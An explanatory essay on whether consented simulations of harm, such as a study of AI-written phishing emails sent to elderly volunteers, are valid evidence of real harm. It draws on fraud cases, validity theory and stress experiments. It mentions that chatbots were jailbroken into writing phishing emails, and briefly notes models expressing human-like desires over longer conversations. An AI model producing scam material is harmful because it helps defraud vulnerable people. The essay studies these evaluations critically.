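# When consented simulations of harm fail as evidence about real harm in AI evaluations

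## Staged harm in AI evaluations and the claims it is used to support

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers and governments use these tests to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. Many evaluations concern harm to people, such as fraud, manipulation or help with building a weapon. Evaluators cannot let that harm happen in order to measure it, so they stage it. Often they use a consented simulation, meaning a staged harm or attack whose targets agreed to take part in a study, even if the researchers did not tell them everything about it. Conclusions about real harm depend on how closely the staged version matches it.

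Staged and real harm can differ greatly in phishing, the use of genuine-looking messages to trick people into giving away sensitive information. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails. One of those who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician whose email offered discounts for seniors. Reuters, which helped run the study, reported in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* that he could not explain why he clicked. The link led to a page that told him about the study and asked him some questions, and he lost nothing.

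Luisa Westphal, a retired schoolteacher of 63 in Johannesburg, followed a link too. A caller claiming to represent South African Airways had promised her cheap flights, and she says that more than R1.2 million left her and her husband's bank accounts within minutes, according to eNCA's *Joburg pensioner loses R1.2m in alleged scam* (2026). Briefly News' *WhatsApp Scam Wipes Out Pensioner's R1.2 Million Savings* describes the aftermath. Nearly R1 million of it came out of her home-loan account, and her monthly repayments then jumped. Her bank confirmed the fraud but regarded the transactions as technically authorised because the thieves had used her login details. It offered her R20,000 as a goodwill gesture and closed the case. Westphal says she was locked out of her accounts for months while demands for payment on them kept coming. Neither report mentions AI, so her case illustrates the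 harm but isn't evidence about the tool behind it.

The physician and the schoolteacher did much the same thing up to the click. The study stopped there, but almost everything that makes her case serious happened afterwards.

### Four ways to stage a harm

Evaluators can use several kinds of stand-in for a real victim. One is the consenting target, a real person who receives the staged attack, as the California volunteers did in their own inboxes. The target's reactions are their own, but the researchers decide in advance how far the consequences can go.

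Role-play participants are also real people, but they act as if someone else's problem, account or illness were their own. A researcher might give participants the mailbox of an invented office worker and ask which messages deserve an answer, or give them a list of symptoms and ask them to get advice from a chatbot. The participants use their own judgement, but a mistake doesn't harm them because the mailbox and the symptoms belong to nobody.

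A synthetic victim is an invented person, either scripted or played by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. One model can play a lonely teenager while another acts as the companion app under test. The evaluator can run thousands of these conversations without hurting anyone. The record contains the app's real behaviour and a model's imitation of how a teenager would respond.

In the remaining kind of staging, a safe task replaces a dangerous one. To test whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon, an evaluator can ask novices to do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, some with the chatbot and some without, and compare the results. The difference is called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task, or its safe substitute, with AI than without it. The people who consent to this kind of study stand in for the attacker,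 and no one plays the victim.

Whose consent a study obtains therefore matters as much as whether it obtains any. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful uses of AI by the user's aim and by who gets hurt. A user may set out to harm others, as in planning a biological attack, may come to harm personally, for instance by relying on an empathetic chatbot and putting off professional help, or may harm others unintentionally, for example by trusting a biased model in a hiring decision. Volunteers who use a chatbot can stand in for the person who delays getting help, but not for the rejected job applicant, who may never have used the system or known about it.

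### Why evaluators do not study the real thing

Ethics boards rule out most of the direct alternatives to simulating harm. Reuters reports that Harvard's Committee on the Use of Human Subjects approved the California study, that all the volunteers consented, and that the researchers took no money or banking information. No such board would approve a study that stole pensioners' savings, which would also be a crime.

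Cost matters too, even in small studies. The California team had only 108 volunteers, so it tested emails from five chatbots and left out a sixth, Google's Gemini. Synthetic victims don't have to be recruited or paid, which is much of their appeal to developers with many versions of a model to test.

Evaluators also need comparable conditions. Real scams differ in the message, the target, the time and the bank's response all at once, so real cases seldom show what the AI contributed. Police complaints come from people who noticed a crime and reported it, so they leave out people who deleted the message. Reuters states that the success rate of phishing messages from actual criminals is impossible to know. In a staged study, researchers can calculate a success rate because they know how many messages they sent.

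### Five claims from one study

Evaluators use staged harm to support at least five different claims, often with the same data. Consent weakens some of these claims more than others, and the California study can illustrate each.

The most modest claim is that an attack can work. A single success is enough to show this, and 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked. An email written by a chatbot can get an older person to open a link from a stranger, and the volunteers' consent does little to undermine that. But the evidence covers only the staged step, since nobody in the study typed in a password and no bank had the chance to stop a payment.

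A claim about how often an attack works also depends on what is counted and who took part. The study recorded 12 clicks among 108 people, or 11 percent, but the researchers sent 268 emails, so the rate per email was about 4.5 percent. A reader comparing the study with other tests needs to know which rate is being reported. Neither is the rate for people who never volunteered. The participants came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, and people who join a study may differ from those who refuse or are never asked, which is known as selection by consent.

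Click counts also don't measure the severity of harm. One of the test emails offered free coffee at a charity event, and a click on it counts the same as a click that led to someone losing their house. Crime figures show how badly counts can mislead about severity. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing in 2025, the most for any type of crime, and 72,984 complaints about investment scams. Yet *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports only $215 million in phishing losses, while IC3 puts investment losses at $8.6 billion. The average loss was therefore roughly $1,100 per phishing complaint and $118,000 per investment complaint. These averages probably overstate the difference, since phishing is often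 the first step in a fraud that is recorded as another type of crime. Even so, phishing is not among IC3's ten costliest types of crime.

Evaluators also use staged harm to say which model is worse. In principle, this comparison should apply fairly well outside the study. If volunteers are more cautious than ordinary people, and equally so towards every model's emails, the ranking can hold even though the rates are wrong. The California data do not support a ranking, for reasons that have little to do with consent. Emails from Meta's models drew 8 clicks out of 91, and emails from OpenAI's GPT drew none out of 33. With so few emails, zero clicks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent Wilson interval, the type of error bar that Heiding and Lermen use), which is higher than the rate observed for Meta. The messages also made different offers,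 so a model could seem harmless because its offer was dull. Reuters warns that the study was not designed to compare the chatbots.

The last claim is about whether the true risk is higher or lower than the measured one. Evaluators often make this claim near the end of a paper, and it can have a good deal of influence in a policy debate. Heiding and Lermen suggest that their figure may be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and received several messages within a few days, which could have made them wary. Reuters gives a reason the figure may be too high, which is that its reporters and Heiding picked the emails that seemed most persuasive. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of the size of the effect, so we cannot tell from the study alone whether the true risk is above or below 11 percent.

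### What "valid" means

These inferences can go wrong when a measure lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't capture what it is named after. Heiding and Lermen describe the volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but their server recorded only that they had opened a link. A click is a proxy outcome, a harmless event that researchers measure in place of the harm. Clicks and harm can be only loosely connected. The previous Christmas, the retired physician had given his credit card details to a real scammer, a much worse mistake than clicking, but he lost nothing because his bank blocked the $200 charge.

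External validity is whether a result holds for people, tasks and situations outside the study. A study can do well on one kind of validity and badly on the other. For example, the California count probably measures clicking among those volunteers well, but it may be a poor guide to clicking among people in their forties at work.

Ecological validity is the hardest of these terms to define. It now generally means how far behaviour or experience in a study matches what happens in the setting the study is about. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, instead used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the environment that the cue indicates. A cue with high ecological validity is a reliable guide to that thing. Westphal's caller knew her name,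 ID number and travel history, and the ecological validity of that knowledge, in Brunswik's sense, would be how well it predicts that a caller really works for an airline.

The modern meaning is closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. Brunswik held that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, from a target specified beforehand. In Brunswik's view, psychologists tended to choose participants so that they could generalise to a population, but then picked the materials by hand. *Keep it real*, a paper on experimental control in neuroscience, recounts this complaint about a "double standard". The complaint fits the phishing study fairly well. The reporters had dozens of chatbot emails and kept the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, so the results describe chatbots' stronger emails rather than their typical ones.

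Holleman and colleagues object to the way researchers now use "ecological validity". They find no agreed definition and no accepted way of measuring it, and they complain that critics use the phrase to dismiss experiments without explaining what is unnatural about them. They also object to "the real world", because it names no particular setting. They advise researchers to specify the context. Instead of complaining that a scam study was unrealistic, a critic would ask whether the targets expected a test, whether their own money was within reach, and whether the scammer telephoned or only wrote. The term remains useful if the person using it names the setting and the feature that is supposed to match.

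Holleman and colleagues quote an older definition from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner that is especially helpful for staged harm. Bronfenbrenner asked whether the environment participants experience has the properties the investigator supposes it has. By this test, a laboratory can be a good place to study how children react to strange surroundings and a bad place to study how they behave at home. A phishing study can likewise pass for the moment of the click, if the volunteer believes the email is real, but it fails for everything after the explanatory page opens.

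### Harm that builds up over time

The harms described so far come from a single message, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many of the AI harms that worry people most develop through repeated exchanges with a system. They call these interaction harms: gradual changes in what users believe, how they behave or whom they depend on. In their example, a college student talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass an ordinary safety test, but over time the system could still shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence in a troubling way.

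Ibrahim and colleagues argue that most current evaluations score a model's responses one at a time and would therefore miss behaviour that appears only later in a conversation. They cite a study in which models sometimes began to express human-like desires only after a few turns. Including human participants does not by itself solve the problem, since an experiment in which each participant reads one AI response is as static as an automated test.

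Ibrahim and colleagues also object that evaluators tend to write test prompts as if all users were the same. Models respond differently to different people, and studies have found that refusals of dangerous requests vary with the user's apparent identity. They add that a test of what a model says cannot establish how its words affect a person. An evaluator can label a reply manipulative without learning whether it changed anyone's decision. They want evaluators to trace how the model's behaviour leads to an effect and to measure that effect directly, as a change in beliefs, actions or dependence. Once experiments with people have confirmed such a link, evaluators could use cheap automated tests to look for the same behaviour.

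The argument is persuasive about the kind of harm that single-response tests overlook, but it relies on examples and other researchers' findings and doesn't estimate how much harm goes unnoticed. The argument also applies to fraud. Heiding and Lermen point out that language models can talk with a target for days or weeks and build trust before asking for money. Their own experiment tested one-off emails, so it provides little evidence about such schemes.

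Longer studies would help with this, but they also make the problem of consent worse. Ibrahim and colleagues consider simulated users, records of real conversations and controlled studies with live participants, and acknowledge that each involves trade-offs in realism, control, cost and ethics. A volunteer who talks to a companion chatbot for three months gives researchers time to see dependence develop, but also knows that the study will end, can leave early, and can call the research team if something goes wrong.

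## Why consent can change the harm being measured

Consent could undermine conclusions about real harm for three reasons. The constitutive argument is that some wrongs partly consist in the absence of consent, so a version with consent is not an instance of them. The causal argument is that people who consent have control, support and a known end point, and that part of the harm to real victims comes from lacking these. The selection argument is that people who agree to take part differ from people who get hurt. Better recruitment could help with selection. A more realistic study might narrow the causal gap, but it would not answer the constitutive argument.

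### Wrongs that depend on a missing permission

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compares consent to magic, arguing that people create rights for others merely by deciding to. *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), her review of a book by the law professor Peter Westen, gives everyday examples: consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game. The bodies may move in the same way, but consent changes whether anyone has done wrong.

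Some laws make lack of consent part of the definition of a crime. Part 7 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult (roughly, a fake intimate photograph or film) without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. If an evaluator tested an image generator by making such images of adult volunteers who had given permission, creating them would not be this offence, even if the images were identical to an abuser's.

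Fraud fits the pattern less obviously, because its victims often agree to the payment. But they don't understand what they are agreeing to, and Hurd follows Westen in holding that consent requires this understanding. Hurd goes further than Westen about threats and argues that coerced consent is not consent.

How much consent matters depends on which kind of harm the evaluator wants to measure. In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguishes harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong, meaning a violation of their rights. For criminal law, he counts only setbacks that are also wrongs. A setback the person agreed to is a "non-wrongful harm", since "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents".

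On this view, consent removes the wrong but not the setback. A volunteer who agreed to lose $500 to a staged scammer, and was never repaid, would lose as much money as a real victim. The constitutive argument therefore rules out any claim to have measured violations, but not a claim to have measured lost money or lost sleep. The California phishing study measured neither of these losses, but that was due to its design, not the volunteers' consent.

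Feinberg also allows for rare wrongs that set back nobody's interests. A fake intimate image that its subject never discovers may be one, although the subject arguably has an interest in privacy whether or not they find out. The British offence is complete once the image exists. An evaluator who measured harm by asking people how distressed they felt would record no harm here.

Not everyone accepts that consent removes the wrong. *Consent to Harm* (2009), a chapter in *The Ethics of Consent*, discusses whether violations of dignity are harms to which a person cannot consent. If they are, a consented version would be a real instance of the harm, and the constitutive argument would fail for them. An ethics board would then have even more reason to forbid the study.

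Many volunteers in staged attacks have only partly consented. Hurd discusses an 1891 case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that she would get an injection. The doctor reasonably thought she had agreed. In Hurd's view this excuses the doctor, but the injection still violated her rights because she never chose it. The California volunteers had agreed to a behavioural study on emails, and it isn't clear that this covered an attempt to trick them. The more researchers conceal, the closer the staged attack comes to a real one, and the less the volunteers have consented to it. Debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why, can repair some of the damage to trust, but it can't supply consent that was missing at the time.

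### What control, an ending and support do

The causal argument is about effects, so evidence can support or weaken it. A volunteer normally has perceived control, the belief that they can stop or limit what is happening, even if they never do. They also know roughly when the study will end and whom to contact if it goes badly. Luisa Westphal, the retired teacher in Johannesburg, lacked both that sense of control and that information.

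Accounts from people who have suffered image-based sexual abuse also suggest this. Clare McGlynn and colleagues drew on interviews with 75 victim-survivors in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, and grouped the harms under five headings: social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. Constancy is close to the opposite of a known end, and isolation is close to the opposite of support. But researchers cannot tell from interviews how much of the suffering came from these features and how much from the images themselves. To separate the two, they have to vary people's control while keeping the event the same, as some stress and pain experiments do.

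A simulation can close the causal gap and leave the constitutive one open. If a participant forgot about the study and felt everything that a fraud victim feels, the evaluator would have a good measure of distress, but no fraud would have occurred. A real fraud can also cause little lasting damage, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment within the hour.

Control may also influence whether people fall for an attack. A message that threatens arrest works by making the target feel trapped, and a volunteer who half suspects the message is part of a study has less reason to feel that way. The same suspicion would probably weaken an offer of free coffee less. If so, consented tests would understate the success of threats more than that of offers.

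### Who agrees to take part

Selection can distort a result even if every volunteer behaves as they would in ordinary life. In an invented example, 80 percent of people have plenty of company and 20 percent are isolated. A romance scam works on 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so its overall success rate is 5.6 percent. But isolated people in this example rarely join studies and make up only 5 percent of the volunteers, so the study would find a rate of 2.9 percent, about half the true one.

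The ranking of scams can also be wrong. Suppose a fake parking fine works on 4 percent of people, isolated or not. It would look more dangerous than the romance scam among the volunteers, where the romance scam works on 2.9 percent, even though the romance scam works on 5.6 percent of the population.

If researchers know who is isolated, they can correct for this by measuring the rate in each group and weighting the groups by their true shares. The correction assumes that isolated people who volunteer resemble isolated people who don't. It also needs enough isolated volunteers, and if they made up 5 percent of a study with 108 volunteers, there would be only about five.

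Attackers choose their targets, so even a perfect random sample of the public would differ from a sample of victims. The caller who reached Westphal, for example, already knew her travel history. To learn what happens to the people criminals pursue, an evaluator has to copy the criminals' choice of targets as well as their messages.

### Four factors in the harm from an attack

The expected harm of an attack is the average harm per attempt, counting the attempts that come to nothing. It has four factors:

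expected harm per attempt = P(reached) × P(acts | reached) × P(loss | acts) × severity

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". An attempt might be one email to one person. The target is reached if the email gets past the filters and they see it. They act if they do what it asks, and they suffer a loss if nothing, such as a bank's fraud check, prevents it. Severity is the average harm among those who suffer a loss.

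Suppose that half of the emails reach their targets, 4 percent of those targets act, a quarter of those who act lose money, and the average loss is $2,000. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.25 × $2,000, or $10 per email. If the average loss were $200,000, the expected harm would be $1,000 per email. A study that measured only the share of targets who act would find 4 percent in both cases.

The different ways of staging harm give information about different factors:

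| Kind of stand-in | What it helps to estimate | What the design fixes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting target | How often volunteers act on the attack, and how often it reaches them if it has to pass the usual filters | The loss, which researchers normally prevent |
| Role-play participant | The judgement behind the decision to act, with nothing personal at stake | Whether the attack reaches anyone, and any loss |
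| Synthetic victim | How the AI system treats a certain kind of user | Every human response, which a script or a model imitates |
| Safe task in place of a dangerous one | The attacker's skill, which affects the number and quality of attempts | Everything that happens to the victim |

At most, these designs measure the severity of effects mild enough for an ethics board to allow, such as a spell of low mood. The causal argument mainly concerns severity, but it also concerns the chance of a loss, since support may prevent one. Selection can distort all four factors. The constitutive argument concerns whether the event whose effects we are adding up is fraud at all, which is outside the formula.

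Multiplying the click rate from a volunteer study by the average loss in police complaints gives a valid estimate of real losses only if both figures describe the same attacks and the same people. People who complain to the police may have faced a quite different scam from the one in the study, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

### When errors cancel out

A study can get every rate wrong and still compare two AI models correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outside the study, scams written by chatbot A succeed 2 percent of the time and those written by chatbot B succeed 6 percent of the time. If the study inflates both rates threefold, perhaps because the evaluators sent only the most persuasive messages, it records 6 percent and 18 percent, and still correctly finds that B's scams succeed three times as often as A's.

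If the study inflates A's rate threefold and B's fivefold, it records 6 percent and 30 percent, and B appears five times as dangerous as A. If it measures A's rate correctly at 2 percent and inflates only B's, to 30 percent, the ratio becomes 15. In general, the measured ratio is the true ratio multiplied by B's inflation and divided by A's. The order reverses once A's inflation is more than three times B's. For example, if the study multiplies A's rate by 6 and B's by 1.5, it records 12 percent for A and 9 percent for B.

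Differences are less robust than ratios. In the case where the study gets the ratio right, B actually produces 40 more victims per 1,000 attempts than A, but the study's figure is 120. A government that used the study to decide how much to spend on protection would start from a figure three times the true one, even though the ranking was right.

Equal inflation is also impossible when success is common, because no rate can exceed 100 percent. If the true rates were 20 percent and 60 percent, a study could not triple both. If it instead tripled the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the recorded rates would be about 43 percent and 82 percent, and the ratio between them would shrink from 3 to 1.9.

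Before trusting a comparison, a reader should therefore check whether the error might be larger for one model. This could happen if one model specialises in threats, because a volunteer's sense of safety may weaken threats more than offers. It could also happen if evaluators hand-pick the best of 40 messages from one chatbot and the best of five from another, which favours the first.

### The defence of artificial experiments

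Many psychologists would reply that these objections are based on a misunderstanding of what an experiment is for. Douglas Mook argued in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* that researchers often do not intend their results to generalise to everyday life. They may be testing what a theory predicts should happen in the laboratory, or finding out what can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, the artificial setting can sometimes strengthen their case.

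The California study partly illustrates that last possibility. If some volunteers clicked even though they had reason to be wary, one could expect unsuspecting people to click at least as often. But that inference holds only if every important artificial feature of the study lowered the click rate, and the team's choice of the most persuasive emails would have raised it.

Mook's reply fully defends the claim that an attack can work. It also defends tests of mechanism, such as an experiment on whether flattery from a chatbot makes people trust its advice more. It doesn't defend claims about how often an attack works, how severe the harm is, or whether the true risk is above or below the measured one, because these are about life outside the study. It helps defend a claim that one model is worse than another only if the experiment has identified the cause of the difference and that cause also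 operates outside the study.

In *Unjustified Generalization*, the psychologist Yoel Inbar (2020) accepts Mook's point but argues that researchers often claim more than it allows. His main example is stereotype threat, the theory that members of a minority do worse on a test because they are anxious about confirming a negative stereotype. Laboratory experiments showed that this could happen in carefully designed conditions, and leading researchers then told the US Supreme Court that real test scores often underestimate minority students. But the effect appears to shrink as studies more closely resemble high-stakes testing. The theory predicted that asking test-takers for their demographic details after the test instead of before would narrow the gap in scores, but in one field trial it did not.

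Inbar also observes that a single positive experiment refutes only the claim that the effect never happens. A skilled researcher who controls every detail can usually find circumstances in which it does. AI evaluators have even more freedom because they can easily change the model, the prompt and the target. A demonstration is therefore most valuable when people seriously doubt that something is possible, and few now doubt that a chatbot can write an email that somebody will click on.

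Comparisons between laboratory and field research give a rough idea of how often the direction of an effect, as opposed to its size, carries over. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues found good agreement across 38 topics in 1999. The social psychologist Greg Mitchell later repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of results. Agreement was still high overall, but in 30 pairs, about one in seven, the laboratory and field effects went in opposite directions. Mitchell's paper, *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, found that workplace psychology predicted field results most reliably and that social psychology had the most frequent reversals. Large laboratory effects held up better than small ones.

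These studies do not isolate consent, and some of the reversals may be chance results around an effect close to zero. The reversals still matter for ranking AI models, because a ranking depends on the direction of the differences between them. Mitchell suggests that one reason for the pattern is that workplace researchers try to recreate field conditions in the laboratory, whereas social psychologists more often try to produce the same feelings with different materials. By that reasoning, an evaluator should prefer a real inbox to a vignette about one.

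### Harms that nobody thought to stage

All of this assumes the evaluator knows which harm to stage. The philosopher Joost Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that controlled testing can anticipate only some harms. Designers of standard tests look for capabilities they already know about, and they struggle to reproduce the organisations and habits into which people will bring a system. Evaluators cannot measure some consequences, such as the automation of jobs, by examining the technology. They also cannot confidently forecast the harms that testing misses, because the settings in which people use these systems are too complex.

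Mollen thinks that language models make the problem worse. Their size makes their behaviour hard to explain, and larger models may acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Researchers dispute whether such abilities are truly "emergent", but Mollen's argument requires only that nobody can list in advance everything a model can do. The formula can't include a harm that nobody foresaw. For example, measuring a click rate very precisely won't reveal that users have begun to rely on the same chatbot for medical advice.

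Real use can reveal such effects, and a small, closely monitored trial may catch them while they are still easy to fix. Mollen is sceptical that they can be fixed. A school or ministry that pays for access to a model usually cannot alter it, and developers cannot redesign a language model in response to one bad outcome as they might redesign a toaster.

Learning from real exposure also means exposing people, often without asking them. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) discusses a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users. The researchers showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then analysed the emotional content of what they wrote. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy, which critics have challenged. The claim is weak by Hurd's standard,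 since few users can have understood that they were agreeing to an experiment on their moods. The design avoided selection by consent among Facebook's users, but it still relied on a proxy, because the words in a post are an uncertain guide to how the writer feels.

Mollen describes further difficulties with such research. People cannot easily opt out of a system that their employer or a government office is testing. Researchers may not be able to identify the people they harm, in which case they cannot compensate them or give extra protection to the vulnerable. Testing may also shift to places with weak oversight, where the people who bear the risks have the least protection, while private companies keep what is learned.

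Mollen reports that the EU's AI Act requires informed consent, safeguards for vulnerable groups and a registered testing plan for real-world tests of high-risk AI outside officially supervised schemes. But these protections change what researchers can learn. In a doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen concludes that researchers cannot uphold informed consent and the right to withdraw in much real-world research without severely altering it. If everyone exposed to a system knows about the test and can leave, the researchers are again studying volunteers.

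Millar and Heppner propose some protections that interfere less, such as keeping existing safeguards switched on during public tests, as medical trials maintain the standard of care. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona after the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking system. Fraud researchers following the same principle would leave spam filters and bank checks in place. This would also improve the measurement, because a test that bypasses a filter overstates how many people an attack would reach.

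They also call for more robust reporting of adverse events, which lets researchers learn from harm they did not stage. Such reports also have limits. Of the 807 automation-related crashes in US data that Millar and Heppner cite, almost all involved Teslas, and Subaru came second with 23. Researchers can't use those counts to compare risk without knowing how far each company's cars had driven with automation switched on.

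## What stress, pain and military training studies show about consent and control

If the causal argument is right, an unpleasant event should do more damage to people who believe they cannot stop it than to people who believe they can. David Glass and Jerome Singer ran the classic tests of this and published them in 1972. They had people work on simple problems during unpredictable bursts of loud noise, and let some of them believe they could switch the noise off.

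Klein, Faraday and colleagues (2004) explain in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating, Frustration, and Cardiovascular Responses* that Glass and Singer's participants adapted quickly to noise and that their work suffered only briefly. After the noise stopped, people who had sat through uncontrollable noise gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle and did worse on later tasks than people who had believed they could stop it. Psychologists call these delayed impairments after-effects, and they were smaller when the noise was predictable.

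A study that ends when the stressful event ends, as the California phishing study did, would miss after-effects altogether.

By 1980, when Sheldon Cohen reviewed this research, studies had also found after-effects from electric shocks and frustrating dealings with bureaucracy. Studies in ordinary surroundings gave results similar to those from laboratories. People also tended to be less sensitive to others after the stress. Giving them more control, or making the stressor more predictable, reduced the effects. But Cohen found that making a task more demanding could also produce after-effects, so after-effects are not a sure sign that someone lacked control.

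Perceived control also seems to help people before an unpleasant event. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* (2012) summarises older experiments in which people who felt in control were less anxious and less physically aroused while they waited for shocks or loud tones.

### What happened when participants gave informed consent

Glass and Singer published their work before US federal regulations made informed consent standard in such experiments. Gerald Gardner was running similar noise experiments when the rules changed. In *Effects of Federal Human Subjects Regulations on Data Obtained in Environmental Stressor Research* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 1978), he reported that the after-effects failed to replicate once the experiments included the new consent procedures.

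A failed replication can have many causes, such as a different mix of participants. Gardner therefore ran a final experiment in which two groups received the same treatment, except that only one went through informed consent. The noise left after-effects only in the group that had not given informed consent.

Gardner tentatively suggested that consent gave participants control over the stressor. Someone who has just read that they may leave at any time knows they can escape the noise, even without a button to stop it. If this explanation is right, the consent procedure unintentionally made the uncontrollable noise in Gardner's experiment controllable.

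This evidence is unusually direct because Gardner varied consent itself. If the result holds generally, an evaluator who asks permission to stage a harm may reduce its effect by asking.

The experiment doesn't establish which part of the consent procedure made the difference, though. When researchers seek consent, they usually tell people what will happen, reassure them about safety and tell them they can leave. Predictability alone reduced after-effects in Glass and Singer's work, so the description of the noise may have helped as much as the right to leave. Informed consent can also change who takes part, if people who can't stand noise read the form and decline. Gardner also tested only one fairly mild stressor.

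An exact repeat would need a group that never gave informed consent, which few ethics boards would now approve. Later researchers have mostly studied people who all consented and varied how much control they had.

Klein and colleagues did this with Glass and Singer's procedure. They recruited 62 healthy non-smokers through newspaper advertisements, paid them $30 each and obtained their informed consent. About a third heard no noise. The others heard 25 bursts over 25 minutes of mixed sounds from office machines and voices in different languages, at more than 100 decibels. Every participant had a button beside the chair. The experimenter told one of the noise groups that pressing the button would stop the noise, but that she would prefer them not to. She did not mention the button to anyone else, and no participant pressed it.

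The participants then tried to trace a diagram without lifting the pen or going over any line twice, which was impossible. The researchers counted their attempts before they gave up. Among women exposed to the noise, those who did not know about the button gave up after fewer attempts than those who did, as Glass and Singer would have expected. Among men, knowing about the button made no difference, and those who had heard the noise made more attempts than those who had not. Blood pressure after the noise was a little lower in people who had perceived control than in the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

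The women's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Gardner's idea, that consent always works like an off switch. All of the women had consented, so on that view the button should have added little. Klein and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how much control they had felt. Everyone in the noise group that had not heard about the button believed they could not signal the experimenter to turn the noise off, so giving consent had evidently not made them feel in control of it.

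The men's results fit Gardner's idea better, but each group contained only nine or ten men, too few to rule out an effect. How researchers present the right to leave may also matter. A sentence on a form may make participants feel less in control than a reminder just before the noise starts. If so, two studies that both obtained consent could differ a good deal in how much control participants felt they had, and a reader would need to know what the researchers told them.

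### Shocks that only some people could stop

Researchers in Mainz, Germany, have since adapted a stricter design from animal research. They give one group a way to end each episode of stress, then give another group episodes of about the same length whatever its members do. This method, which psychologists call yoking, ensures that people without control don't receive more of the unpleasant stimulus.

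Experiments that let only some volunteers stop a stressor don't always produce the expected difference between the groups. In the first of two experiments in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* (Meine, Schüler and colleagues, 2020), the stressor upset people, but those who could stop it did not feel reliably less helpless than those who could not. Negative mood rose significantly only among people who had control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

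In their second experiment, with 98 people, they changed the task so that participants had to work out for themselves how to stop the stress. This time, people without control felt 0.60 standard deviations more helpless than people with control. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person without control would report more helplessness than a random person with control about two times in three. But mood worsened by similar amounts in both groups. In a new task afterwards, where everyone could escape, those who had lacked control became less efficient as the task went on.

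A larger study had similarly mixed results. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave electric shocks and bursts of white noise to healthy adults aged 19 to 30. Fifty could end each episode by learning which key went with which shape on a screen. Another 80 pressed keys that did nothing, although the researchers had told them the right key would work. A further 38 did the task without shocks or noise.

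People with working keys felt less helpless than people whose keys did nothing, but anxiety and depressed mood changed by about the same amount in both groups. Control limited the rise in negative mood only among women, and that result changed when the researchers put extreme scores back into the analysis. Klein and colleagues also found one effect only in women, but it was on a different outcome, so it is too early to call this a pattern.

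Participants' sense of control only partly matched the control they had. Meier and colleagues used a statistical model to group people by how their ratings of control changed during the task. Of the 80 people whose keys did nothing, 38 fell into groups in which perceived control was moderate or rising. Across both shock groups, people who felt little control reported more helplessness and a larger increase in depressed mood. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign how much control people felt. Those who felt little control had also received slightly longer shocks on average. The researchers did randomly assign who got working keys, so the effect of those keys on helplessness is causal.

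These experiments probably understate the effect of control on a real victim. Meier and colleagues excluded anyone with a past or present psychiatric diagnosis and set the shocks at a level each person called "unpleasant", two steps below "really painful" on the scale. Everyone had given written consent, and two people chose not to continue after the first appointment. They therefore compared people who could stop each shock with people who could only leave the study. A fraud victim may be able to do neither, and these results don't show how much worse that is.

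Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) pooled 208 laboratory studies of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Cortisol rose most in tasks where participants could not control the outcome and others could judge them. It also took longest to return to normal after these tasks. The comparison is mainly between studies, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of this result. Still, it suggests that a simulation can leave out an important source of stress if participants' mistakes are private or anonymous.

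### Pain in the laboratory and pain from illness

Consent is only one difference between a staged experience and a real one, as an older dispute about painkillers illustrates. Henry Beecher wrote in *Science* in 1959 that pain from very different diseases and injuries responded consistently to a given dose of a narcotic, but that pain experimenters produced with the usual methods of the time did not. A researcher who tested a narcotic only on laboratory pain might have concluded that it hardly worked.

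In the terms used for AI evaluations, this was a failure of construct validity. The experiments hurt, but the pain was not a good stand-in for the pain that doctors treat. Researchers found the difference by comparing how the two kinds of pain responded to the same drug. Asking volunteers whether they felt pain would not have revealed it.

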